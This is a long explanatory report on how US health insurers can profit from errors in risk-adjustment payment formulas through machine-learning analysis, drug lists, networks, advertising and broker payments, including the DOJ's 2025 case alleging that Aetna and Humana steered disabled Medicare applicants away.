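### Searching for groups that the formula underpays

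A member may be unprofitable because of a combination of attributes rather than a single one, such as a drug class. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined by Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (Zink and Rose, 2021) presents a method that searches for such combinations instead of testing groups that a researcher chose beforehand.

Zink and Rose first fitted the payment formula by ordinary regression, adjusting for geographic market, and calculated each person's residual. They then used a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees on random samples of the data, to predict the residuals from age band, sex and twelve chronic conditions. Each tree repeatedly splits people, for instance into those with and without heart disease, choosing the split that best separates high residuals from low ones. The people at the end of each branch form a group, such as those with asthma,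 heart disease and a mental health disorder. Zink and Rose built 1,000 trees for each of three years, kept the groups that appeared in at least 1 percent of the trees every year, and ranked them by average residual.

One study of the marketplace formula used data on a million privately insured adults in each year from 2016 to 2018. For most individual conditions, people who had the condition cost about $1,500 to $5,000 more than the formula predicted. The shortfalls were much larger for some combinations of conditions. Among groups of at least 10,000 people, the most underpaid cost $10,000 to $29,600 more per person than predicted, in a population whose average spending was $6,500 to $7,000. People with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder cost up to $12,000 more than predicted, which exceeds the sum of the shortfalls for the three conditions separately. Insurers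 gained less than $1,000 per person on the overpaid groups, which were mostly people with no chronic conditions.

These shortfalls probably overstate what anyone could have predicted, because the marketplace formula uses same-year diagnoses and Zink and Rose also defined their marketplace groups by same-year conditions.

When they applied the method to Medicare's 2017 formula, using conditions from the year before, they found no group that was consistently underpaid or overpaid. The largest average errors were about $500, and the groups with these errors changed each year. This is good evidence that common combinations of the twelve conditions leave plans little to exploit. It does not cover people who differ in ways outside the list, such as frailty or reluctance to see doctors. The method can also miss groups that take many splits to define. A tree limited to eight final groups can use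 at most seven conditions to define any one group, so it could not isolate people with none of the twelve, even though V28 overpays for people without chronic conditions.

A regulator could use such a search to add payments for certain combinations or to require good coverage for the people it finds. An insurer could use the same search to decide whom to avoid. It doesn't have to run the search itself, because published research increasingly shows which groups are profitable under a given formula, as van de Ven and van Kleef point out. The regulator's task is harder because it must find a correction that plans cannot manipulate and that does not leave new groups underpaid. Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands used a decision tree to find combinations and added them to their national formulas. The results were mixed, and payments for some other groups became less accurate.

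### Replacing the regression inside the formula

A regulator could also use machine learning to set the payments. In *A Machine Learning Framework*, Rose (2016) found that a combination of algorithms predicted spending better than ordinary regression, and that a much simpler formula kept most of the accuracy of the full one. A formula that used fewer diagnoses would leave plans with fewer diagnoses to record aggressively.

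Later tests show how much the algorithm contributes. *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators* (Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues, 2020) compared linear regression with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both methods used 2016 age, sex and diagnoses to predict 2017 spending for 1.18 million privately insured adults. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Franklin, a gradient boosting model, against V28 on people in traditional Medicare who were 65 or over, lived in the community and had no Medicaid benefits.

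| Study and measure | Regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Irvin and colleagues: R-squared | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Irvin and colleagues: average error per person | $6,992 | $6,637 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: R-squared, dollars | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: R-squared, logarithm of cost | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: average error per person | $7,409 | $7,223 |

Franklin's average error in dollars is only 2.5 percent smaller than V28's. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Franklin as three times more accurate, but that is true only on a logarithmic scale, where predicting $200 for a member who costs $100 is as serious an error as predicting $100,000 for one who costs $50,000. They prefer that scale because a few huge bills dominate the ordinary R-squared, but a plan's profit depends on the error in dollars.

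Franklin's main advantage over V28 is among people who cost little. In this population, 47 percent have no condition that counts under V28, so it prices them by age and sex alone. Franklin ranks these people by cost far better than V28 does, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.08. Among the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, the middle half of actual costs spans $437 under Franklin and $1,881 under V28, so a plan has less to gain by picking among them under Franklin. In the tenth with the highest predicted costs, the spans are nearly the same, $21,721 under Franklin and $22,131 under V28.

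Some of the gain comes from extra information, because Franklin uses nearly all diagnosis codes, including the vague and discretionary ones that CMS excludes to limit manipulation. A code for a minor infection probably helps partly because it shows that the person goes to the doctor. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that Franklin would be harder to exploit because a code's effect depends on the person's other codes and can be negative. Shenfeld nevertheless told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that Franklin is not totally immune to gaming and that an "arms race" between CMS and insurers is a real concern.

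A payment formula can fit costs better overall without reducing the underpayment of particular groups. Linear regression guarantees that payments and costs balance for each condition in the formula, but boosted trees do not. In the study by Irvin and colleagues, the machine learning model still paid $516 too little per person in areas where the most people lacked health insurance. Adding data on local poverty, education and similar conditions changed this to an overpayment of $83, which was within the margin of error, but R-squared stayed the same. The added data also raised the overpayment in one set of very poor areas from $331 to $510. Van de Ven and van Kleef cite a Dutch simulation that compared several payment formulas against a model an insurer might use for selection. In one comparison of two formulas, the one with the higher R-squared left the insurer with more to gain from selection.

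Shenfeld and colleagues simulated how much Franklin might save if private plans attracted people who cost less than predicted. With weak selection, the overpayment per member per year fell from $110 to $87. With the strongest selection they tried, it fell 16 percent, from $510 to $427. They estimated annual savings of $750 million to $3.25 billion, but the upper figure is based on a cut of $99 per member. The fall from $510 to $427 is only $83, which would save about $2.7 billion. Even the $510 overpayment is less than half of the roughly $1,158 per member implied by MedPAC's estimates. If the same percentage cuts applied to that amount, about four fifths of the overpayment would remain. The simulation also ties enrollment to people's actual costs, including costs nobody could have predicted, so it does not isolate the part of the overpayment that a better formula could prevent.

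Johnson lists machine learning among the options for improving Medicare's formula and warns that complex models may be harder to interpret. MedPAC's staff may explore such models for a possible report chapter in June 2027.

### Whether plans use such models to select members

There is little evidence that insurers use predictive models to select members, though they certainly have such models. *High-cost high-need patients in Medicaid* describes a score that UnitedHealthcare uses across its business to predict which patients will stay among the costliest 5 percent. The company used it to choose people for a program that coordinates complex care, a legitimate and useful purpose. The academic researchers who analyzed the program's population were not allowed to know what went into the score. A regulator that saw only the score could not tell whether an insurer used it to help expensive patients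 or to discourage them from staying.

Rose and colleagues cite research showing that some plans cover the drugs of unprofitable groups less generously, and a 2016 complaint that marketplace insurers designed their coverage to deter people with HIV. They also cite 22,300 workers with advanced analytical skills at US insurance companies, including 3,200 statisticians. The differences in drug coverage are evidence that insurers respond to incentives, but insurers don't need machine learning to know that HIV drugs are expensive. The hiring figures cover all kinds of insurance, and companies also employ analysts to set prices and detect fraud.

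A plan has detailed claims only for people it covers or has covered, so its predictive model can score them much better than people new to the plan. To influence whether new people enroll, the plan has to apply what it learned from its members to features everyone can see, such as its drug list, network and copayments.

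## Benefits, networks and drug lists that attract the healthy and put off the sick

A plan that must accept every applicant still sets its own network, drug list, copayments, waiting times and approval requirements. People with different illnesses need different services, so a plan that makes one service worse changes who applies, even though everyone sees the same terms. Economists call this service-level selection. The methods listed in *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* include declining to contract with the hospitals that people with a certain condition prefer and setting high copayments for the drugs they take.

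### Which services a plan gains by restricting

Insurers have a motive to select members through benefits because everyone pays the same premium. If an insurer could charge each kind of person a premium that matched their cost, it would have no reason to offer anyone poor coverage. With a uniform premium, changing a benefit also changes who joins, as Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017) explain in *Screening in Contract Design*. Risk adjustment removes the motive only if the premium and the adjustment together match the cost of the people the benefit attracts.

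Frank, Glazer and McGuire (2000) modeled this decision for plans that control care mainly by making it easier or harder to get. They describe how tightly a plan rations a service with a "shadow price". If the shadow price of physiotherapy is 2, the plan supplies it only when a dollar of treatment is worth at least two dollars to the member. At a shadow price of 1, the plan supplies all the physiotherapy that is worth its cost.

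*Measuring adverse selection in managed health care* (Healthcare Economist, 2006) describes a trade-off in which a plan that rations more tightly spends less on each member but attracts fewer members. The plan therefore loosens access to a service until the extra care costs as much as the extra members bring in. It will be generous with physiotherapy if better physiotherapy attracts profitable members, but stricter if it attracts people on whom the plan loses money, because the plan then bears those losses as well as the cost of the treatment.

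Ellis and McGuire (2007) turned the theory into an index that researchers can calculate from claims data:

incentive to restrict a service = F × ρ × D

F is predictability, or how much people's forecasts of their own spending on the service differ from one another. One way to measure it is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by average spending. ρ is predictiveness, the correlation between a person's spending on the service and the plan's loss on that person, which is what the plan spends on all of their care minus everything it receives for them. D is the demand response, or how readily people change plans because of the service. The plan gains by restricting the service when the index is positive and by being generous with it when the index is negative.

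In the earlier example, Medicare pays $12,000 for each of a hundred members who share a risk score. The 80 light users cost $6,000 each and the 20 heavy users $36,000. All the heavy users go to a specialist clinic that costs $3,000 each a year, and they know in advance that they will need it. Clinic spending averages $600 per member with a standard deviation of $1,200, so F is 2. It rises and falls exactly with the plan's losses, so ρ is 1 and F × ρ is 2. Forty of the light users have regular sports massage, which costs $300 each a year. For massage, F is 1.22 and ρ is −0.41, so F × ρ is −0.5. The plan therefore gains by making massage easy to get and the clinic hard to reach. For broken-hip surgery, F × ρ would be zero however much the plan loses on those patients, because people don't choose a plan expecting to break a hip.

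The plan's gain from dropping the clinic depends on how many heavy users move to a rival. If five move, the plan avoids $120,000 in total losses on them, compared with $15,000 in clinic bills for the five. If nobody moves, the plan saves only what it would have spent at the clinic.

The theory predicts that a plan will restrict even a cheap service if its users are unprofitable, and will leave an expensive one alone if the payment covers its users' costs. A wish to save money would not by itself explain this pattern. In the model of Frank and colleagues, every plan rations the same services, and healthy and sick members do not sort into different plans, so researchers look for services that plans cover poorly on average.

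### Drug lists in the US marketplaces

Drugs for chronic illness suit this kind of selection well because applicants know which drugs they take and can look up how a plan covers them. A plan's formulary, or drug list, groups drugs into tiers with different charges. In typical mid-level marketplace plans in 2015, the average copayment was $41 for a preferred brand-name drug and $73 for a non-preferred one. About two thirds of plans charged a percentage of the price for drugs on the specialty tier, the most expensive tier. A member charged 20 percent for a drug that costs $4,000 a month would pay $800 a month, and by the ninth month would reach that year's legal limit of $6,600 on out-of-pocket spending. With a monthly copayment of $73, the member would pay $876 over the whole year.

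Jacobs and Sommers (2015) found that marketplace plans in several states had put an entire class of common HIV drugs, including the generics, on a tier with high charges. An insurer that wants members to use cheaper drugs charges more for the expensive ones and less for their substitutes. Putting the whole class on a high tier leaves people with HIV no cheaper drug in it to switch to, so it is better suited to keeping them away than to steering them to cheaper drugs. In *Exchange Benefit Designs Increasingly Place All Medications for Some Conditions*, the consultancy Avalere examined 20 drug classes and found that 51 percent of plans placed every multiple sclerosis drug on the highest tier, and 29 percent did so with the HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. But multiple sclerosis drugs are very expensive, so an insurer that cared only about its drug bill might have done the same.

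Geruso and colleagues designed their study to separate the two motives. They first used the claims of 11.7 million people with employer and other private insurance to identify drugs whose users would be unprofitable for a marketplace plan. For each person, they added up all medical costs and calculated the premium, risk adjustment payment and temporary federal reinsurance payment for very expensive members that a marketplace plan would have received. They then averaged costs and payments over the users of each of 220 drug classes. These people were not in marketplace plans, so the marketplace drug lists could not have affected their use of drugs.

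For most classes, payments roughly matched costs. Some of the exceptions were large.

| Users of | Average cost | Average payment | Plan's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that widen blood vessels, for angina | $24,129 | $25,758 | +$1,629 |
| Cardiac glycosides, for heart failure and irregular heartbeat | $24,480 | $37,338 | +$12,857 |
| Biological response modifiers, mainly for multiple sclerosis | $61,245 | $47,268 | −$13,977 |
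| Gonadotropins, for infertility | $21,848 | $6,522 | −$15,326 |

Plans lost money on infertility patients because infertility did not count in the marketplace formula. They made money on many people with heart disease, and across all classes, how much people cost was almost unrelated to how profitable they were. An insurer that avoided expensive patients would have turned away some of its most profitable customers.

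The second step compared the drug lists of 501 marketplace plans in 2015, with 10.2 million members, and about 3,200 plans that large employers ran for 47 million people. These employers have little reason to select through drug lists, because people get this insurance through their jobs and the marketplace payment formula does not apply to it. The regression was

share of a class's drugs that the plan restricts = β × (incentive to avoid the class, in marketplace plans only) + class effect + plan effect

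"Restricts" means that the drug is on the specialty tier, needs special approval, or is not listed as an ordinary covered drug. The class effect accounts for anything about a drug that leads both kinds of plan to restrict it, such as its price or limited medical value. The plan effect accounts for marketplace plans being stricter overall, as they restricted 59 percent of drugs and employer plans restricted 43 percent. β then measures whether marketplace plans were especially strict with the classes whose users lost them money.

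When the incentive to avoid a drug class's users was one standard deviation stronger, marketplace plans restricted 4.6 percentage points more of the drugs in that class, relative to employer plans. Marketplace plans restricted 53 percent of drugs in classes with very profitable users (the 90th percentile of profitability) and 76 percent in classes with very unprofitable users (the 10th percentile). In employer plans, the shares were 43 and 45 percent. The gap between marketplace and employer plans was widest for the 5 percent of classes with the strongest incentive to avoid their users.

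Marketplace insurers were somewhat stricter than employers with classes whose drugs or users were expensive, but this does not fully explain the pattern. When Geruso and colleagues controlled for both kinds of cost, the effect of unprofitability remained. Drugs in a class made up about 6 percent of its users' total costs on average, and never more than 19 percent, so a drug's own price was usually a small part of the plan's loss. In unprofitable classes, marketplace plans also restricted generics and the cheapest tenth of drugs.

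Control of low-value care is a more plausible alternative explanation, because charging more for a drug that people overuse is good insurance design. But separate Medicare estimates of how much people cut back on each drug class when its price rises were unrelated to the incentive to avoid that class. The results also held in the 28 classes with no generics, where insurers could not have been steering people toward generics.

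Bargaining with drug makers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Insurers buy drugs through pharmacy benefit managers, companies that negotiate prices and design drug lists for many clients. Geruso and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared marketplace and employer plans that used the same manager in the same state. Differences in the managers' general skill or bargaining power therefore can't explain the pattern, but a manager could still have obtained better rebates for one kind of client than for the other.

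The study has no data on which people joined which plans, so it cannot show that the restrictions kept anyone away. But the effect was nearly twice as large for the most popular drugs in each class, which applicants are most likely to look up. This suggests that insurers had applicants in mind. The comparison also missed the HIV case, because the class that includes HIV drugs covers many other antivirals and its users as a whole were not unprofitable.

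### Changes in payment and Medicare's drug plans

Medicare's drug benefit, Part D, began in 2006. Private insurers provide it, either in plans that cover only drugs or as part of Medicare Advantage, and the government pays them by diagnosis under a separate formula. Carey (2013), in *Government Payments and Insurer Benefit Design in Medicare Part D*, used the fact that the government left these payments unchanged until 2011, though it had estimated them from the drug spending of federal retirees in 2002 and Medicaid members in 2000. Meanwhile, new drugs made some diagnoses more expensive to treat, and expiring patents made others cheaper. Each new drug lowered a plan's yearly profit on a person with the diagnosis by about $35, and each new generic raised it by about $25.

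Plans set lower copayments for drugs that treated newly profitable diagnoses. Carey estimates that paying plans $10 more for a diagnosis would have lowered copayments for its drugs by more than $7 but only very slightly raised the share of plans covering them. As a result, people with unprofitable diagnoses paid at least $1.5 billion more, about 9 percent of members' total out-of-pocket spending, and people with profitable diagnoses paid that much less.

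A drug's quality or price could affect both its copayment and how profitable its users are. Carey therefore used only the part of profitability that came from new drugs and expired patents, and in another version left the drug in question out of the profitability calculation. The results were similar. But new generics might lower copayments for reasons unrelated to selection, so a change in government payments alone would be a better test. Medicare revised many of its diagnosis payments between 2010 and 2011, and Carey's later paper, *A Time to Harvest*, found that insurers then cut copayments for the diagnoses whose payments had risen. Because the revision did not change the drugs' price or medical value, this is the best evidence in these studies that payment errors drive benefit design.

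Lavetti and Simon (2018), in *Strategic Formulary Design in Medicare Part D Plans*, used the difference between two kinds of drug plan. A Medicare Advantage plan also bears its members' medical costs, so it can use its drug list to attract people whose medical coverage is profitable. A drug-only plan has no such incentive. According to Geruso and colleagues, Lavetti and Simon found that drug coverage followed the profitability of the people who took each drug, but found little sign that plans used approval requirements in the same way. If anything, plans were less likely to leave unprofitable people's drugs off the list.

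Medicare Advantage plans have another reason to cover certain drugs well, because drugs that keep members out of hospital save the plan money. A drug-only plan gets none of that saving, because traditional Medicare pays the hospital bill. *Externalities and Benefit Design in Health Insurance* (Starc and Town, 2015) models how drug-only plans raise traditional Medicare's costs by ignoring these savings. A difference in drug coverage between the two kinds of plan therefore doesn't prove selection. A plan trying to save on hospital care would favor drugs that prevent expensive complications, whoever takes them, while a plan trying to select profitable members would favor drugs taken by people whose risk-adjusted payments exceed their costs.

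Insurers can use drug coverage to attract healthy members only if people consider it when they choose a plan. Peterson (2025), in *Adverse Selection and Technological Change*, studied drug-only plans that were generous when expensive new drugs arrived, including cures for hepatitis C approved in 2013 and 2014. Some plans gave extra coverage for these drugs in the "doughnut hole", a range of yearly spending in which the standard benefit paid much less. Between 2013 and 2018, their costs rose by $588 per member, or about 35 percent, relative to plans that gave no extra coverage.

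Nearly all of the increase came from drugs other than the new ones. The people who switched into the generous plans were more expensive in many ways, so better coverage of a few drugs attracted people who also needed many others. Risk scores in the generous plans rose only 2.7 percent, and accounting for them reduced the cost increase only from $588 to $563. Premiums rose by about 52 percent, members with low costs left, and the generous plans lost 49 percent of their market share. An insurer that saw this would have learned to be careful about generous coverage, even if it never intended to exclude the sick.

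### Hospital networks and copayments for care

Insurers can also select members through their hospital networks, because some patients are attached to particular hospitals. Shepard (2016) studied the insurance exchange that Massachusetts ran before the Affordable Care Act, where only some plans included the state's prestigious and expensive "star" hospitals. These plans attracted people who were loyal to those hospitals and used their expensive care when they fell ill, which gave insurers a strong reason to leave the hospitals out.

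Selection and price are more closely tied in hospital networks than in drug lists. Two people may have the same illness and risk score, but one has an operation for $20,000 at a community hospital and the other insists on a star hospital that charges $35,000. The plan receives the same payment for both. If it drops the star hospital and the second person has the operation at the community hospital, the plan has controlled its costs, which is much of the purpose of a network. If the second person moves to a plan that still includes the star hospital, the first plan has shifted the cost to a competitor. Dropping the hospital can do both, and the share of these patients who leave determines how much of the saving comes from selection. A better formula for predicting illness would do little to reduce the selection that comes from loyalty to an expensive hospital.

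Medicare Advantage networks tend to be narrower than those of employer plans. In a Brookings (2026) comment letter to CMS, the economist Matthew Fiedler suggested that imperfect risk adjustment may be one reason, because it discourages plans from appealing to people whose costs the formula underpredicts. Plans can also negotiate lower prices by threatening to exclude hospitals, so they would have a reason to keep networks narrow even if every risk score were exact.

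*Service-Level Selection*, by Park, Basu and colleagues, compares copayments in Medicare Advantage before Medicare phased in the CMS-HCC model (2001 to 2003) and afterwards (2007 to 2009). Park and colleagues expected the model to change which people were unprofitable, and expected plans to raise charges for the services those people needed. Copayments for those services did rise more than copayments for other services. High-cost members became more likely to leave their plans than other members who were equally ill by the model's measure, and members unhappy with their out-of-pocket costs left more often. Park and colleagues estimate that plans saved $5.2 billion by passing these members' costs to the federal government.

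Comparing services with one another accounts for anything that raised all copayments alike, such as general medical inflation, but deals less well with other changes between the two periods. In 2006 Medicare began paying for drugs and introduced the current bidding system, and both changes gave plans reasons to redesign their benefits. Plans may also have raised charges most for services they thought members overused. Unlike Geruso and colleagues, Park and colleagues had no plans outside Medicare to compare with, so their evidence that selection drove the copayments is weaker. The departures do fit the theory, since they were concentrated among people who were expensive for their scores.

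### What benefit rules prevent

Rules can require a plan to offer a benefit, but they do not change whether offering it is profitable. In 2015 a marketplace plan had to cover at least one drug in each class of a standard list, or as many as its state's benchmark plan covered if that was more. The rule did not specify tiers, so a plan could cover every multiple sclerosis drug and still put them all on the specialty tier. Geruso (2017) reports in *Screening in Exchanges* that the federal health department has called placing most or all drugs for a condition on the highest tiers one sign of discrimination. That test would catch the HIV case but miss a plan that put only the few most popular drugs for a condition on a high tier.

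New York has banned specialty tiers. Geruso and colleagues doubt that such bans can solve the problem, because plans have other ways to make a drug hard to get. Marketplace plans required prior approval or a trial of another drug first for 10 percent of drugs, compared with about 1 percent in employer plans. They used approvals and exclusions more for drug classes whose users are unprofitable. If a regulator banned those restrictions too, a plan could require members to order the drug from its own mail-order pharmacy and make the pharmacy difficult to deal with.

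Medicare's rules for drug plans are stricter. When Carey studied them, plans had to cover two drugs in each class and every drug in six protected classes: HIV drugs, cancer drugs, antidepressants, antipsychotics, anticonvulsants and immune suppressants. Plans could still set different copayments, provided that members paid 25 percent of drug costs overall in the main phase of coverage. A plan could therefore charge more for one drug if it charged less for another. Payment errors strongly affected copayments but hardly affected whether plans covered a drug. The coverage rules may explain that difference, although insurers may also have found copayments a sufficient deterrent.

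Medicare Advantage plans must have enough doctors and hospitals of each listed type within a set travel time and distance of their members, so a plan needs cardiologists and oncologists in its network to operate in a county. The rule does not require the providers that patients prefer, and a plan can meet it without the cancer center that the sickest patients would choose.

In 2025, the Inflation Reduction Act eliminated the doughnut hole in Medicare's drug benefit and capped members' yearly out-of-pocket spending on covered drugs, at $2,000 for that year. Above the cap, plans now pay 60 percent of the cost. Under the earlier design, they paid 15 percent in the top phase of coverage and Medicare paid most of the rest. On $50,000 of spending in that phase, a plan's share rises from $7,500 to $30,000.

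High copayments now do much less to deter people who take very expensive drugs, because those people will reach the out-of-pocket limit in almost any plan that covers the drug. The limit doesn't help if a plan leaves the drug off its list or refuses to approve it, so these decisions now matter more when such people choose a plan. Plans also bear much more of the cost now, so an error in the diagnosis payment can cause a larger loss. Avalere's *Risk Adjustment Under Part D Benefit Redesign* reports continuing concerns about how accurately the drug formula pays for certain conditions, and notes that errors lead plans to design their drug lists to limit losses.

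Peterson simulated less generous federal reinsurance for drug-only plans under the old rules and found that the share of people in the generous plans would have fallen to 1.6 percent. This is not a forecast for 2025, because the new limit on out-of-pocket spending gives every member much of the protection that only the generous plans used to sell. But it shows how much the generous plans had relied on the government to pay for their most expensive members. Under the new design, plans depend more on the accuracy of the diagnosis payments.

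## Advertising, brokers and the steering of disabled applicants

A plan's drug list and network influence only the people who compare them, and many people never look at most of the plans open to them. A plan also affects who joins by choosing what to advertise, where to advertise it and which callers its sales agents help. Regulators can inspect copayments, but they rarely hear from people who never learned that a plan existed.

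### Gym memberships and television markets

A free gym membership appeals most to people who are fit enough to use it. In *Fitness Memberships and Favorable Selection in Medicare Advantage Plans* (2012), Cooper and Trivedi compared 11 plans that added this benefit in 2004 or 2005 with 11 similar plans that did not. They used a survey of members' health to see how new members differed before and after the benefit was added. The share of new members in excellent or very good health rose by 4.7 percentage points more in the plans that added the benefit than in the others. The share who had difficulty walking fell by 7.4 points more, and the share with limits on moderate activities fell by 9.2 points more.

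The CMS-HCC model does not include walking ability, so a plan gains if its members walk more easily than other people with the same diagnoses. But the survey did not measure costs. Healthier people tend to have fewer recorded diagnoses and bring the plan lower payments, which would cancel part of the gain.

A gym benefit may also improve members' health. *Managed-Medicare Health Club Benefit and Reduced Health Care Costs Among Older Adults* compared 4,766 members of one Medicare Advantage plan who used its gym benefit with 9,035 members of the same age and sex who did not. The gym users cost more at the start, about the same in the first year, and $500 less by the second. People who use a gym benefit may be more motivated to look after themselves in other ways, so the study cannot show that exercise caused the savings. A plan could reasonably offer the benefit either to improve members' health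 or to attract healthier members.

A plan can select members by choosing where it advertises. Aizawa and Kim (2018), in *Advertising and Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets*, found that Medicare Advantage insurers advertised more where they could gain more from attracting healthy people. In the model they estimated of how people choose plans and how insurers set premiums and advertising, advertising mainly attracted healthy people who had just become eligible for Medicare. It also lowered premiums substantially, because insurers with healthier members could charge less, so sick members of the same plans may have benefited. Medicare still overpaid for the healthy recruits. The data come from the early 2000s, when diagnoses had little or no effect on payments, so the incentive may be smaller now.

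### An audit of German sickness funds

An experiment can separate the insurer's choices from the applicant's more cleanly than either study does. Bauhoff (2012) ran such an experiment in *Do health plans risk-select?* He contacted German sickness funds, the insurers in the country's main public system, as fictitious applicants from different regions. The funds had to accept every applicant, and the payment formula did not adjust for regional differences in cost, so a fund could expect a lower margin on a person from a high-cost region than on a similar person from elsewhere.

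In an audit that used invented applicants, funds were less likely to reply to applicants from higher-cost regions, such as western Germany, and less likely to follow up with them. The applicants' own preferences cannot explain the difference, because the applicants were not real. The audit measured replies, not enrollment, and a determined applicant could still have joined. It is still better evidence of selection by insurers than a comparison of members' health, because only the applicant's location varied.

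### How Medicare Advantage brokers earn their money

About a third of people choosing Medicare coverage seek help, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's DOJ Accuses Medicare Advantage Insurers of Paying 'Kickbacks' for Primo Customers*. Many of them call brokers, who sell several insurers' plans and earn a commission from the insurer. CMS caps that commission. In 2021 the limit in most states was $539 for a new enrollment and up to half that for each renewal. By 2025 the limit for a new enrollment had risen to just over $600. A broker who instead helped someone stay in traditional Medicare and buy a separate drug plan could earn at most $109 in the first year, so commissions favor private plans in general.

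A broker's commission does not depend on the member's health, so it gives the broker no reason to prefer a healthy caller to a sick one. CMS warned in 2008 that tying broker pay to health status could violate the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids paying for referrals to federal health programs. CMS marketing rules also bar plans from targeting people by health status or income and from implying that a plan is only for seniors.

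Insurers may also pay brokers for other work, such as training and customer service, at no more than its market value. That limit is much harder to enforce than a dollar cap. The Biden administration tried to replace it with a cap of $100 per enrollment, but a court in Texas put the rule on hold.

### The alleged payments for enrollments

On May 1, 2025, the US government sued three insurers, Aetna (owned by CVS Health), Humana and Elevance Health (formerly Anthem), accusing them of using marketing payments to get around the commission cap. It also sued three large brokers, eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote. Andrew Shea, who then worked at eHealth, had begun the case in 2021 under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States Files False Claims Act Complaint* notes that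 these are only allegations.

The government alleges that the insurers paid the brokers hundreds of millions of dollars between 2016 and at least 2021, including more than $80 million from Aetna and more than $230 million from Anthem to GoHealth alone. The contracts described the payments as being for marketing or sales leads, but emails that the government quotes refer to numbers of enrollments. SelectQuote offered Humana 4,210 sales for $742,500, or about $176 each. GoHealth received $750,000 to bring in 3,000 Humana members, or $250 each. An eHealth executive joked that Humana was paying $15 million a year for a website that produced 15 enrollments.

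The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint in Partial Intervention of the United States of America* alleges that the brokers, in return, set up teams of agents who sold only one insurer's plans, paid agents extra for selling them, and at times stopped selling competitors' plans. Buying enrollments this way brings an insurer more members, but not necessarily healthy ones. The allegations against Aetna and Humana go further.

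### The alleged limits on disabled members

The government alleges that Aetna and Humana tracked what share of each broker's enrollments were people under 65, who qualify for Medicare mainly through disability, and made marketing money depend on keeping that share low. It does not make this allegation against Elevance.

In March 2016 a Humana sales executive wrote that funds would "dry up quickly" for brokers with a high share of sales to people under 65. A year later Humana told HealthPlanOne, a broker that is not a defendant, that it could not get marketing money while that share was above half. In October 2016 Aetna told eHealth that a payment of about $113,000 depended on a share of 27 percent or less. In May 2017 Aetna considered holding back $250,000 until eHealth had kept the share at 30 percent or less for four weeks.

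HealthPlanOne allegedly took no more than a quarter of its leads from people under 65, and tested a phone menu that would send further calls from them elsewhere. Many of those callers would have heard only a ringing tone. For at least a month from June 2016, eHealth allegedly removed Aetna's plans from its agents' screens when callers from certain states gave a birth date that made them under 65. Aetna allegedly expected this to cut eHealth's sales by 30 to 40 percent. According to an eHealth executive, Aetna's Medicare sales chief had said he "would prefer margin over sales."

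eHealth also told the companies that sold it leads to stop sending people under 65, and Aetna had it hide 30 plans in New Jersey and Texas from every caller for 2017. At Aetna's request, eHealth later stopped advertising Aetna's plans on television in New Jersey.

Humana's own reports show the share falling at two of the defendant brokers:

| Broker and enrollment season | Under 65, first year | Under 65, next year |
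|---|---|---|
| eHealth, fall 2016 and fall 2017 | 45.6% | 37.8% |
| SelectQuote, fall 2016 and fall 2017 | 40.4% | 30% |
| eHealth, rest of 2016 and rest of 2017 | 54.6% | 43.4% |
| SelectQuote, rest of 2016 and rest of 2017 | 50.6% | 40.7% |

A falling share of disabled members does not prove that fewer disabled people joined. A broker with 500 disabled members among 1,000 could cut the share from 50 to 33 percent by adding 500 older members, without turning anyone away. Humana suggested that HealthPlanOne could either do this or take fewer disabled leads. The emails about filters and rejected calls are therefore stronger evidence of steering than the percentages.

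In their emails, the insurers also gave the most natural defense, that they only wanted a fair mix from brokers whose advertising attracted unusually many disabled people. Aetna managers often cited a national average of 32 percent disabled. But an eHealth executive reported in May 2019 that disabled people made up about 22 percent of its Aetna sales and that Aetna wanted 13 to 15 percent. If he was right, Aetna was asking for a share far below the average its own managers cited.

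### Why members with higher payments could still lose money

Plans generally receive higher payments for disabled members. The insurers judged whether the payments were enough by dividing what they spent on a group's care by what Medicare paid them for it. A ratio above 100 percent means a loss even before administrative costs. In February 2016, the ratio was over 130 percent for Aetna's under-65 members who had come through eHealth. Two years later, Aetna's Medicare sales chief wrote that the company lost money on disabled members because "we do not get enough revenue adjustments."

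One possible cause is that the disabled people who answer a broker's advertisement need more care than people in traditional Medicare with the same score. The formula was also cruder when Aetna calculated its 130 percent, because CMS did not introduce separate versions for disabled people living in the community until 2017.

Plans may also have lost money on disabled members because they managed their care poorly. In 2020 the same Aetna executive wrote that these members complained a lot because the company did not seem to meet their expectations. He added that he would have liked to address their needs, but for now he could only restrict their number. Such plans could have improved their care, but turning to brokers was quicker.

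The evidence about Humana's losses is weaker. A finance director wrote in July 2017 that the ratio of care spending to payments for disabled members had improved from very high levels in 2015 and before, but was still well above the ratio for other members. A higher ratio does not always mean less profit per person. A plan that receives $15,000 for a disabled member and spends 88 percent of it on care keeps $1,800, while a plan that receives $10,000 for an older member and spends 85 percent keeps $1,500. The government quotes no dollar figures that would show whether Humana earned less on each disabled member. Its account does show that Humana believed these members were bad for business, which is enough to explain the alleged pressure on brokers.

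Some employees objected. In 2017, Shea warned his managers at eHealth that Aetna's threats were "very likely illegal." An Aetna sales executive told colleagues in 2019 and 2021 that sales staff should not discuss the subject with brokers.

### The defense and the ruling of March 2026

All six companies deny the allegations. In court they argued that CMS allowed the marketing payments, and that a health plan is not an "item or service" under the Anti-Kickback Statute. On the disability allegations, Aetna, Humana and the brokers argued that nobody could have submitted false claims for people who never enrolled. They added that the government had not identified any disabled person whom the alleged conduct affected, and had received the coverage it paid for.

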